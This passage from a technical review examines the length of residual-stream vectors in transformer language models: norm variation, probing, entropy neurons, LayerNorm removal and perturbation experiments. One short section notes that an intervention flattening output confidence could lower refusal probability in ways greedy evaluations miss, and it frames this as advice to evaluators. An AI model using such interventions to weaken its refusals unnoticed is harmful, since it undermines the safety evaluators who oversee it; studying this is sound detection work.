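Pooling all the positions in a prompt raises the coefficient of variation above 100 per cent in every model except Gemma, which comes very close. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token is enough to explain this. Suppose the first token in a 100-token prompt has norm 20 and the other 99 have norm 1. The mean is 1.19 and the standard deviation is about 1.89, so the coefficient is 159 per cent. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with the same outlier, it would be 59 per cent. Aparin and Gaintseva found the same dilution when they added positions one by one from the start of the prompt. The early tokens dominated the coefficient at first and mattered less as more text was added.

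A pooled coefficient is a poor measure of how much norms vary among ordinary tokens, and a typical norm calculated from pooled positions can be very inaccurate. In the example, the mean of 1.19 overstates the length of an ordinary token by 19 per cent. Most steering methods change generated tokens, whose norms vary by only 11 to 16 per cent in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the norms of generated tokens vary by 90 per cent.

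Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that Gemma's high variation comes from its "post-norm" architecture. The term can mislead, because the original post-norm design should keep norms nearly equal. Gemma 2 has the sandwich-norm design mentioned earlier, which doesn't normalise the stream itself, so the stream can have any length. It was the only model in the comparison with this design, and it also differs from the others in its training data and in many other ways, so testing the hypothesis would require two models that differ only in normalisation.

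Norms became more alike near the end of the network. In all seven models, the coefficient was lowest after the last block.

### Are the vectors on a thin shell?

High-dimensional geometry suggests a reason to expect nearly constant norms. Suppose that a vector has d independent entries, each normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. Each squared entry has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared norm has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Its relative spread is √(2d)/d, or √(2/d). Taking the square root halves a small relative spread, which gives

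coefficient of variation of ‖h‖ ≈ 1/√(2d)

With 4,096 entries this is 1.1 per cent, so nearly all such vectors would lie close to the surface of a sphere and differ almost entirely in direction.

Guda (2026) tested this prediction in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measuring the thin shell in seven of the paper's 18 models, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Averaged over layers, the norms had a coefficient of variation between 2.3 and 3.6 per cent, roughly two to three times the value for independent entries. Wider models tended to have thinner shells, and the fitted exponent was −0.50 ± 0.18, which agrees with the predicted −0.5 but is imprecise. Llama 70B exceeded Guda's limit of three times the theoretical value, but Guda counted it as a pass because it had run in a compressed 4-bit format, which adds noise.

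Guda's coefficients for two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, were only 3.6 and 2.7 per cent, while Aparin and Gaintseva found 17 to 88 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. The difference is most likely due to the prompts. Guda used 40 short questions with very similar wording, each asking for a one-word answer and ending in "Final answer:". The vectors came from the last token, so they all belonged to the same token in nearly the same context. Aparin and Gaintseva used text as varied as code, stories and news.

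The choice of layer can't explain the difference, because Gemma-2-9B showed high variation at most depths. Model size might contribute, since the two papers tested different sizes, and running Guda's questions through Gemma-2-9B would show whether it does. The gap is smaller in the other model families but in the same direction. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama instruct model, Guda's figure is 3.2 per cent, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva's average is 8.0 per cent. By the formula above, about 490 independent entries would produce a spread of 3.2 per cent, and about 80 would produce 8.0 per cent.

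The thin shell is therefore well supported for similar prompts but not for text in general. Guda also argues that normalisation at every layer constrains the norm of the stream, but pre-norm models don't normalise the stream itself. Massive activations are consistent with the finding because they hardly change from one prompt to another, so they can make up most of the norm while adding little to its variation.

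### Probing for concepts

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether the variation in norm carries information about concepts. For each of the seven models, they trained linear probes on four datasets: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. One probe received the full vector, another the vector scaled to unit length, and a third only the norm. Random guessing would be correct about half the time.

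| Dataset | Model | Full vector | Unit length | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% |
| SST-2 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| SST-2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| SST-2 | Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |
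| CivilComments | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| CivilComments | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| CivilComments | Gemma-2-9B-it | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |

Scaling the vectors to unit length changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Norm-only probes scored between 45 and 58 per cent. All seven norm-only probes on TruthfulQA scored above 50 per cent, which might indicate a faint signal, but they scored far below the probes with access to direction.

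The comparison between full and unit-length vectors is weaker evidence than it looks. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where w and b are learned, and answers according to the sign. Since w · h = ‖h‖ · (w · ĥ), changing the norm can't flip the sign when b is zero. A linear probe also can't calculate the norm, which is not a linear function of the entries, so it may fail to use information that the norm does carry. The comparison therefore shows only that a linear probe does as well without the norm. The norm-only probe is the only one that tests the norm itself, but it sets a single threshold, so it would miss a concept that made some norms unusually large and others unusually small.

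Gemma is the most informative case because its norms vary so much. A norm can identify a concept only if it varies with that concept. Suppose that true and false statements have the same wide spread of norms around an average of 100. Knowing that a vector has norm 160 then doesn't help classify the statement. The variation comes from other properties, such as the kind of text.

Wide variation unrelated to a concept makes the norm harder to use for detecting that concept. If the norms of two equally common classes follow normal curves with the same standard deviation s, and their means differ by Δ, the best threshold classifies an example correctly with probability Φ(Δ/(2s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's norm-only accuracy of 53.8 per cent on TruthfulQA therefore requires a Δ of about 0.19 standard deviations. Llama's norms vary by 6 per cent on that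 dataset, so its class means would have to differ by about 1 per cent. Gemma's norms vary by 51 per cent, so its class means would have to differ by about 10 per cent for the same accuracy.

Direction has a clear advantage over the norm for sentiment and toxicity, but the Gemma results do not extend this to truthfulness. The unit-length probe for that concept reached only 58.4 per cent, so the experiment shows little linear information about it in either the direction or the norm. Aparin and Gaintseva's steering tests showed that the norm still matters for interventions, because it affects how fluent a steered model's text is.

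### Part of speech and parse depth

A vector's norm carries slightly more information about grammar than about concepts. When Vardhan and Teja probed Pythia-410M for part of speech, probes using the norm beat guessing by 13 points but did far worse than probes using direction.

| Layer | Norm only | Direction only | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 82.4% | 94.3% |
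| 8 | 19.7% | 82.6% | 93.3% |
| 12 | 18.8% | 81.5% | 93.2% |
| 16 | 19.2% | 79.1% | 89.8% |
| 20 | 19.3% | 74.5% | 87.3% |
| 23 | 32.7% | 75.8% | 92.5% |

Norm predicts part of speech best in the early layers, and its accuracy is close to chance (16.7 per cent) from layer 8 to layer 20. Word frequency could explain the early peak, because articles and prepositions are among the most common words and the norm of an input embedding often depends on word frequency.

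The breakdown and the paper's headline comparison differ on how far the full vector outperforms direction alone, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the headline figures the full vector scores 82.3 per cent, only 0.7 points above direction alone. In the breakdown it averages 91.6 per cent against 79.9, a gap of almost 12 points. The larger gap may not be due to information in the norm itself, since the norm-only probe does worst in layers where the gap is still wide. It may instead arise because training settings that suit vectors of length 20 work less well for vectors of length 1. The results fall in the same order in both tables, with direction far ahead of norm, but how much is lost by discarding the norm in Pythia remains unclear.

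Vardhan and Teja also compared norms with parse depth to see whether this might explain why rescaling harmed Pythia's subject–verb agreement. Parse depth is the number of steps from a word up to the root of its sentence's grammatical tree. In "The dog barked", the verb is the root and has depth 0, "dog" has depth 1 and "the" has depth 2. Deeper tokens tended to have longer vectors, with a correlation of r = 0.142.

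This correlation is real but weak. Parse depth accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in norm (0.142² ≈ 0.02), and the p-value is below 10⁻⁴⁵ because the sample has so many tokens. Word type could explain part of that 2 per cent, because articles tend to sit deep in the parse tree and main verbs near the top.

Vardhan and Teja found that rescaling the vectors reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotating them reduced it only to 0.126. They think this explains the damage to agreement. But rescaling tokens at random would weaken any correlation with norm, and rotating a vector preserves its norm by construction. The result therefore doesn't show that the model uses the norm to find a word's place in the sentence.

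### Information that predictions don't follow

A vector's norm can carry information about a token and its context without determining what the model predicts next. Haim and McNamee (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*. They paired vectors for different tokens in Wikipedia passages, then measured the angle and Euclidean distance between the vectors in each pair and the difference between the model's predictions at the two positions.

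In roughly the last third of the layers, pairs with a smaller angle had more similar predictions. Distance showed no stable relationship with the predictions. For two vectors x and y separated by an angle θ, distance and angle are linked by

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖‖y‖ cos θ

If all the vectors had the same norm, the distance between two of them would depend only on the angle, and both measures would rank the pairs in the same order. The difference between the results must therefore come from variation in the norms that doesn't track the predictions. When every vector came from a full-stop token, distance and angle both tracked the predictions more closely in deeper layers.

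Haim and McNamee then intervened on 144 calendar questions, such as which month is two months from March. At each layer they rescaled a vector to the average norm of vectors for a different month, without changing its direction. This didn't move the answer towards the new month at any layer. Giving the last token's vector the average direction for a different answer, while keeping its norm, did change the model's preference in the last third of the layers. But the rescaling was probably a much smaller change, because last-token norms in Llama and Qwen vary by only a few per cent even across unrelated texts, and the averages for different months are likely to be even closer. The experiment shows that norm doesn't distinguish the months, but it can't show that large changes of norm are harmless.

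A network can learn to encode information in a vector's magnitude. In the GRU result mentioned earlier, which Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024, small networks learned to repeat a sequence of tokens. They stored each token along the same direction wherever it occurred, and gave each position in the sequence a different order of magnitude. The sequence "a, b" might become a + 0.1b, and "b, a" would become b + 0.1a. To recover the sequence, the network read the largest component, removed it and repeated this with the next, which is why the researchers called these "onion" representations.

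Onion representations are a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis because they mark a token's position by the size of its component, with no separate direction for "b in second place". Normalisation in a transformer would remove only some of this position information. Dividing a + 0.1b by its norm keeps the ten-to-one ratio between the components, so a sublayer could still tell that a came first. But if the vector held only one token, stored as b for the first position and 0.1b for the second, normalisation would make the two versions identical, because they differ only in norm.

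## Vector length as a control on the model's confidence

A model can control its confidence by adding length to the last stream vector in directions that the unembedding almost ignores, even though the final normalisation removes the vector's overall length. The usual measure of confidence is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

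In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) traced this mechanism to a few neurons in the last MLP. A neuron is one entry of an MLP's hidden layer. It adds n·w to the stream, where n is its activation, which depends on the context, and w is its fixed output vector. Katz and Belinkov had noticed in 2023 that some neurons have very long output vectors that hardly affect the logits. Gurnee and colleagues rediscovered these neurons in 2024 and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activations changed the entropy of the output more than raising other neurons' activations did.

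### How extra length flattens the distribution

Suppose the final stream vector is (10, 0) and the unembedding uses only the first coordinate. An entropy neuron adds (0, 7.5), which gives (10, 7.5) and raises the norm from 10 to 12.5. Dividing by the norm then gives (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), so every logit is multiplied by 0.8.

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
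| With the neuron | 3.2, 1.6, 0 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 | 0.58 |

The first token is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin. Dividing the original logits by a temperature of 1.25 has exactly the same effect.

The neuron's write also turns the vector by about 37 degrees, and the effect depends on that turn. Lengthening (10, 0) to (12.5, 0) would change nothing, because normalisation scales both vectors to (1, 0). The extra length matters only because it lies in a direction that adds to the norm but not directly to the logits.

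If the write has length f and is at right angles to a stream vector of length h, it multiplies the logits by

1/√(1 + (f/h)²)

Adding a vector a fifth as long as the residual stream therefore shrinks the logits by only 2 per cent, so a neuron needs a large output to have much effect this way. This is consistent with entropy neurons having long output vectors. Weight decay penalises long vectors, so Stolfo and colleagues infer that training would have shrunk these if they did nothing useful.

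In models with LayerNorm, the ranking of tokens can change slightly because the bias β in the final normalisation adds a fixed amount to each logit that doesn't shrink with the rest of the logit. Two tokens with nearly equal logits could therefore swap places.

### The effective null space

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it maps to zero. Stolfo and colleagues looked for one in the unembedding using singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and a singular value for each. The singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along that direction. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and from about the 755th onwards the singular values are close to zero. Because these values aren't exactly zero, the researchers call the space spanned by the last k directions an effective null space. They set k to 12 for GPT-2 Small and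 to 40, about 1 per cent of the directions, for LLaMA-2 7B.

The measure of how far a neuron writes into this space is

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

where the columns of V₀ are the last k directions. The numerator is the length of the part of w that lies in the effective null space, so ρ is 1 for a neuron that writes only there. For a random vector in GPT-2 Small, ρ would typically be about √(12/768), or 0.13.

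Stolfo and colleagues had chosen the neurons by a different criterion. For every neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, they computed the cosine between its output vector w and each token's row of the unembedding, and took the variance of these cosines over the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron shifts all logits by a similar amount, and a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output. They selected six neurons with low variance and a long output vector. All six wrote almost exclusively into the effective null space.

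### Ablating the neurons

To test whether these neurons act through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this in two ways. For the total effect, the final LayerNorm recalculated its scale after the change. For the direct effect, they froze the scale at its original value. The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is then

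1 − direct effect / total effect

The six entropy neurons had a much larger total effect than direct effect, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly.

The researchers found the same kind of neuron in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2 7B. In LLaMA-2 7B, ablating these neurons across 4,000 tokens changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the most likely token. About 80 per cent of the effect passed through normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, but only 30 to 40 per cent did in the Pythia and Gemma models, where most of the effect reached the logits directly.

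One possible cause of the variation is dropout, a training method that sets random entries to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had smaller singular values, especially the last ten or so, and therefore a more distinct null space.

A model can also adjust its confidence by means other than norm. In Pythia 410M, the same researchers found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall distribution of tokens, which is roughly what the model predicts when it is uncertain.

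### A neuron that hedges on repeated text

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has one of the strongest effects. When it is highly active, the model's loss rises slightly where it would have predicted the correct token, but the model avoids very large losses where it would have confidently predicted the wrong one. In one example, the model gave a high probability to "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss when a different token came next.

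The effect is largest on repeated text, where a model can predict the next token by copying. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the repetition, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence. This reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70 per cent. In natural text with a repeated string of six tokens, the reduction was up to 20 per cent.

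Copying depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. When the researchers made the strongest induction head attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation on repeated text dropped from about 9 to about 4, so the neuron's response depends partly on attention heads several layers earlier. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up on this link by studying entropy neurons when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

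### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, they should stop working without it. The GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues made without LayerNorm provide a test, because they divide by a fixed number, so extra vector length no longer shrinks the logits. The table gives the average loss on the filtered validation set.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
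|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

After LayerNorm was removed from GPT-2 Small and Medium, the same entropy neurons were still identifiable and their long output vectors still pointed mostly into the effective null space, but they had lost their function. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three together lowered entropy by more than 3 per cent and changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent. In the version without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither entropy nor loss. Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons somewhat, but they still had a measurable effect in the comparison model, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm kept.

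GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The 0.019 is inferred from the confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, because the paper prints the value as 0.0019, which is outside that interval.

Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that kept LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the LayerNorm-free model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. GPT-2 XL also doesn't fit the pattern well. Its calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025, and ablating its top three neurons moved its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

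Normalisation had been preventing a few extreme failures. On the unfiltered version of the same dataset, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the difference, with losses as high as 5 million on single tokens. These sequences contained characters, such as tabs, that were missing from the fine-tuning text. The unfamiliar input probably produced very long vectors, which a fixed divisor could not bring back to a normal length.

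Removing LayerNorm also made vector lengths more even within the network. The first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium stayed between about 300 and 500 in length, whereas it grew to about 3,600 in the models with LayerNorm. Attention sinks became less common, with the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention falling from 55 to 45 per cent.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in direct logit attribution, a common tool for estimating how much each component contributes to a logit. The tool holds the normalisation scale fixed, so it misses any effect a component has by changing the vector's length. For attention heads, its average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect in the original GPT-2 Small and zero in the version without LayerNorm.

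The 2026 conference version of the paper has a narrower title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and a more cautious conclusion, that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance once training is over. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference*, instead removed normalisation during training, gradually replacing it inside the blocks with a fixed linear map. This raised the loss only slightly, but they found that the final normalisation has a separate role in anchoring the scale of the output. Entropy neurons depend on this final normalisation.

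### Evidence from newer models

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons explain why instruction-tuned models differ in confidence from their base models. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selected the ten with the lowest variance across the logits. At least eight of the ten were the same before and after post-training, with nearly identical weights. The paper concludes that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence.

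The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the comparison covered only weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still be more or less active after post-training. The selection rule returns ten neurons for any model, so being selected doesn't show that the neurons in Llama-3.1 or Mistral work through normalisation.

Xu (2026) raises a larger challenge, concerning the null space itself, in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. In ten base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen3 families, Xu replaced each final vector's component in the lowest 5 per cent of singular directions with its average, and compared the result with random changes of the same length. The logits moved less than they did under the random changes, as expected, but the predicted probabilities changed several times more on average,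 as measured by KL divergence.

This is possible because a singular value weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while a prediction usually depends on only a few. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible. A small change in the difference between their logits can change which one the model predicts, even if the other logits hardly move. Xu found that the two leading candidates differ along the lowest singular directions much more than two random tokens do. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

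Xu's band is broader than GPT-2 Small's null space, which covers under 2 per cent of the directions and has singular values near zero. In the models Xu studied, the squared singular values in the lowest band averaged 31 to 41 per cent of the overall mean. These values are small but far from zero, so a neuron that writes into such a band could change the preferred token as well as the model's confidence.

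Only the two Qwen3 models had singular values near zero, two in the 8B model and three in the 1.7B model. These directions made up 43 and 38 per cent, respectively, of the squared length of the change that Xu applied to the whole band. The final vectors therefore vary a great deal along directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero, as they would if their length adjusted Qwen3's confidence. Xu did not test for entropy neurons, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

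### How an evaluator would notice

An intervention near the output can change confidence even if it alters only the vector's norm. In the worked example, doubling the stream vector just before the last MLP, from (10, 0) to (20, 0), raises the leading token's probability from 0.80 to 0.85. The MLP reads a normalised copy of the vector, so the neuron still adds (0, 7.5). This now shrinks the logits to 0.94 of their size without the neuron, instead of 0.8. An intervention that adds length in ignored directions would lower confidence.

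A test that always takes the most likely token would miss both changes because the answers would stay the same, but sampling would reveal them. If the most likely token in the example begins a refusal and the other two begin compliant answers, flattening the distribution lowers the chance of a refusal from 0.87 to 0.80. This raises the chance of at least one compliant answer in five independent samples from 51 to 66 per cent.

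Evaluators can look for this by recording entropy and calibration error alongside accuracy, with and without the intervention. If entropy shifts but the most likely token rarely changes, the intervention has probably acted like a change of temperature. Comparing logits is a more exact check, because a pure change of temperature multiplies every difference between two logits by the same factor, as in the example, where both gaps shrink from 2 to 1.6.

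Xu used a version of this check by removing the part of each logit change that was proportional to the original logits. A substantial effect remained, so rescaling could not fully explain the changed predictions. When little of the effect remains, adjusting the sampling temperature should largely undo the intervention's effect on the output. Perplexity alone can't show whether an intervention mostly rescaled the logits or also changed them in other ways, which matters for steering methods that raise perplexity by changing the norm.

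## Disturbing direction and length by equal amounts

Near the output, changing a vector's norm mostly alters the model's confidence. In the middle layers, many sublayers still act on the altered vector, so the effect is harder to predict. Comparing changes of norm with changes of direction also requires a common measure of size. Doubling a vector's length moves it much further than turning it by one degree, so any extra damage from the doubling might only reflect the larger move. Vardhan and Teja therefore moved each vector the same Euclidean distance in both cases.

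### The matching formulas

Let δ be the chosen distance. Multiplying h by α moves it by |α − 1| · ‖h‖, so the magnitude perturbation uses

α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

with plus or minus chosen at random. The angular perturbation picks a random unit vector v at right angles to h and turns h towards it by an angle θ:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (cos θ · ĥ + sin θ · v)

The norm stays the same, and the squared distance between h and h′ is 2‖h‖²(1 − cos θ). Setting this equal to δ² gives

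θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

When a vector of norm 20 is moved a distance of 5, scaling changes its norm to 15 or 25, while rotation turns it by 14.4 degrees.

A rotation can move a vector by at most twice its norm, and shrinking a vector by more than its norm reverses it. Vardhan and Teja state that typical norms of 15 to 25 kept their experiments within these limits. This can't be true of every token at their largest distance, 20, because a vector of norm 16 would be multiplied by −0.25, reversing it, whenever the minus sign was chosen.

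They ran most of the experiments on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and perturbed every token position at each of layers 8 to 15. They measured loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences with an average of 43 tokens. They tested grammar on 200 sentence pairs from the subject–verb agreement part of BLiMP, a broader grammar test. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject, as in "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Each experiment used five random seeds.

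### Loss and agreement

The unperturbed model had a loss of 4.107 and chose the grammatical sentence 89.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the turn calculated for a vector of norm 20.

| Distance | Turn | Added loss, scaling | Added loss, rotation | Ratio | Agreement, scaling | Agreement, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9° | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | | |
| 2 | 5.7° | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | | |
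| 5 | 14.4° | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 29.0° | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 44.0° | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 60.0° | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | | |

Rotation raised the loss more than changing the length did at every distance, but the ratio between the two effects varies too much with distance for a single figure to describe the model. The ratio falls partly because the loss from rotation soon levels off. Rotation at a distance of 10 raised the loss to 11.2, while a uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give about 10.8. This contradicts Vardhan and Teja's suggestion that the model can't do worse than random. The rotated model must have been confidently wrong about some tokens.

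The order was reversed on subject–verb agreement. At a distance of 5, scaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, while rotation lowered it by 1.6, or about three of the 200 pairs. At a distance of 10, scaling brought accuracy close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Vardhan and Teja call this a cross-over dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for when two kinds of damage each impair a different ability. They conclude that direction and magnitude have partly distinct roles.

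After rotation, the model predicted text very badly but still chose the right verb form 87.9 per cent of the time. Its loss was 7.9, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,600, up from 61. Loss depends on the probability of the correct token, while the agreement test depends only on which of two probabilities is larger, so rotation can raise the loss without changing the agreement result if it lowers both probabilities by the same factor. Suppose that, after "The dogs", the model gives "run" a probability of 0.04 and "runs" 0.01. If rotation divides both by 43, the loss on "run" rises by 3.76, but "run" is still four times as likely as "runs".

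This explanation is an inference, and it requires the damage to be very similar in the two sentences. If each token of an eight-token sentence loses 3.76 in log-probability, the sentence's total falls by about 30. The falls in the two sentences would have to differ by less than the original margin, which is only 1.4 in the example. That is plausible if both sentences received the same random rotations, but much less plausible if the rotations were drawn separately, and the paper doesn't specify which. Separate draws would also be a problem for scaling, because the test might then compare a sentence with lengthened vectors to one with shortened vectors. Reporting the margin between the two sentences before and after each perturbation would help show how much of the result concerns grammar.

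If the agreement result is sound, one possible reason is that attention's output is added to the residual stream. The model needs attention to bring information about the subject to the verb's position. Lengthening the stream vector there makes attention's output a smaller share of the sum, and shortening it makes what the position already held a smaller share. Vardhan and Teja instead point to the correlation between norm and parse depth, which is too weak to explain much of the result.

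### How the errors grow with depth

Both perturbations initially move the vector by the same distance, but the distances soon diverge. Vardhan and Teja measured how far the perturbed vectors were from the original ones at later layers, using δ = 5. The "accumulation" columns roughly estimate the distance that repeated perturbation would produce if the layers neither enlarged nor corrected the error.

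| Layer | Rotation, measured | Rotation, accumulation | Scaling, measured | Scaling, accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 23.1 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| 15 | 35.9 | 14.1 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 78.4 | | 26.2 | |
| 23 | 123.8 | | 38.9 | |

The expected values, which are not from the paper, are calculated by treating the eight rotations as independent steps at right angles to one another, so k steps end at a distance of 5√k from the start. The eight scalings are steps along one line with random signs, so some of them cancel.

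The paper reports that the rotation error grew 24.8 times and the scaling error 7.8 times, but both figures include error added by the seven perturbations after the first. Up to layer 15, the perturbations adding up accounts for most of the scaling error. The rotation error is about two and a half times what this accumulation would produce, so the layers must have enlarged it. After layer 15, when the perturbations stopped, the two errors grew by similar factors, 3.4 for rotation and 3.1 for scaling. The model therefore treated the two errors differently mainly within the perturbed layers.

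The two perturbations are matched at each step but not over the whole experiment, because repetition also makes the total rotation larger than it appears from the table of results. If the norm stays at 20 and the layers add nothing, eight random rotations of 14.4 degrees turn a vector by about 39 degrees in total. Eight scalings leave its direction unchanged, and four increases and four decreases of 25 per cent would shorten it by only about 23 per cent.

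### What the repair experiments show

To trace how the damage spreads, Vardhan and Teja ran the model without perturbation and stored the outputs of its attention sublayers. They then perturbed the stream and replaced the disturbed outputs with the stored ones. If the damage travels through attention, this substitution should undo part of it. In a separate experiment, they did the same with the outputs of both LayerNorms in each of layers 8 to 15. The table gives the share of the added loss that each substitution removed.

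| Model and repair | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, attention | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Pythia-410M, LayerNorm | 13.7% | 29.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B, attention | 23.8% | 2.0% |
| OPT-1.3B, attention | 27.0% | 34.4% |

In Pythia-410M, attention repair helped more against rotation, and LayerNorm repair helped more against scaling. Most of the benefit of attention repair came from layers 12 to 15. Repairing only those layers recovered 25.0 per cent of the damage, compared with 6.4 per cent for layers 8 to 11. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction acts substantially through attention and magnitude partly through LayerNorm. They also measured how widely attention spread over the tokens. Rotation increased this spread five times as much as scaling did, but slightly reduced it in Pythia-1.4B, so they rely on the repair results instead.

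The LayerNorm result is puzzling, because LayerNorm discards the overall scale of its input. At the first layer to read a vector h rescaled by a positive α, the stored output is practically the same as the one it replaces, so the repair has no effect there. It can help only after the next write f, because αh + f points in a different direction from h + f. The repair therefore restores the direction of the vectors that later sublayers read. On this reading, scaling changes the relative weight of old and new content, and LayerNorm transmits the resulting change of direction but not the magnitude.

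The same reasoning helps to locate the remaining 70 per cent of the scaling damage. Vardhan and Teja suggest that it flows through the MLPs and the residual stream, which they did not repair. But restoring both LayerNorms gives the MLPs in layers 8 to 15 their normal inputs, so the MLPs there write what they would have written anyway. Suppose that two successive scalings multiply the stream by a and b, with writes f₁ and f₂ after them. The repaired stream is then

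b(ah + f₁) + f₂

instead of h + f₁ + f₂. Every write is correct, but the proportions are wrong, and the later layers receive them that way. Most of the scaling damage probably comes from these wrong proportions.

The rotation figures are harder to reconcile. Attention in layers 8 to 15 reads the output of LayerNorm, so repairing LayerNorm should also restore attention's outputs and recover at least as much as repairing attention alone. It recovered only half as much. One possibility is that the disturbed MLPs partly correct the rotation, and repairing LayerNorm removes that correction by making them produce their usual outputs. Another is that attention repair extended beyond layer 15, which the paper's description doesn't rule out. The two experiments also seem to have started from slightly different losses, since the LayerNorm figures imply an undisturbed loss of about 4.21 rather than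 4.107.

### Replication in other models

In Pythia-1.4B, rotation again damaged the loss much more than changing the length did, by factors of 56.8, 24.4 and 6.0 at distances of 2, 5 and 10. These ratios are two to five times as large as in the smaller model. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction may matter more at larger scale, but caution that they compared only two sizes. Longer vectors alone could also explain the larger model's higher ratios. In the smaller model, the ratio falls from 23.2 at a distance of 2 to 5.4 at a distance of 5, and the larger model has almost the same ratios at 5 and 10. If its vectors are two to two and a half times as long, the same absolute distances are smaller relative to their length. Vardhan and Teja report no norms for Pythia-1.4B that would test this, and no agreement results for it, so their evidence for the reversal between loss and grammar comes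 from only one model.

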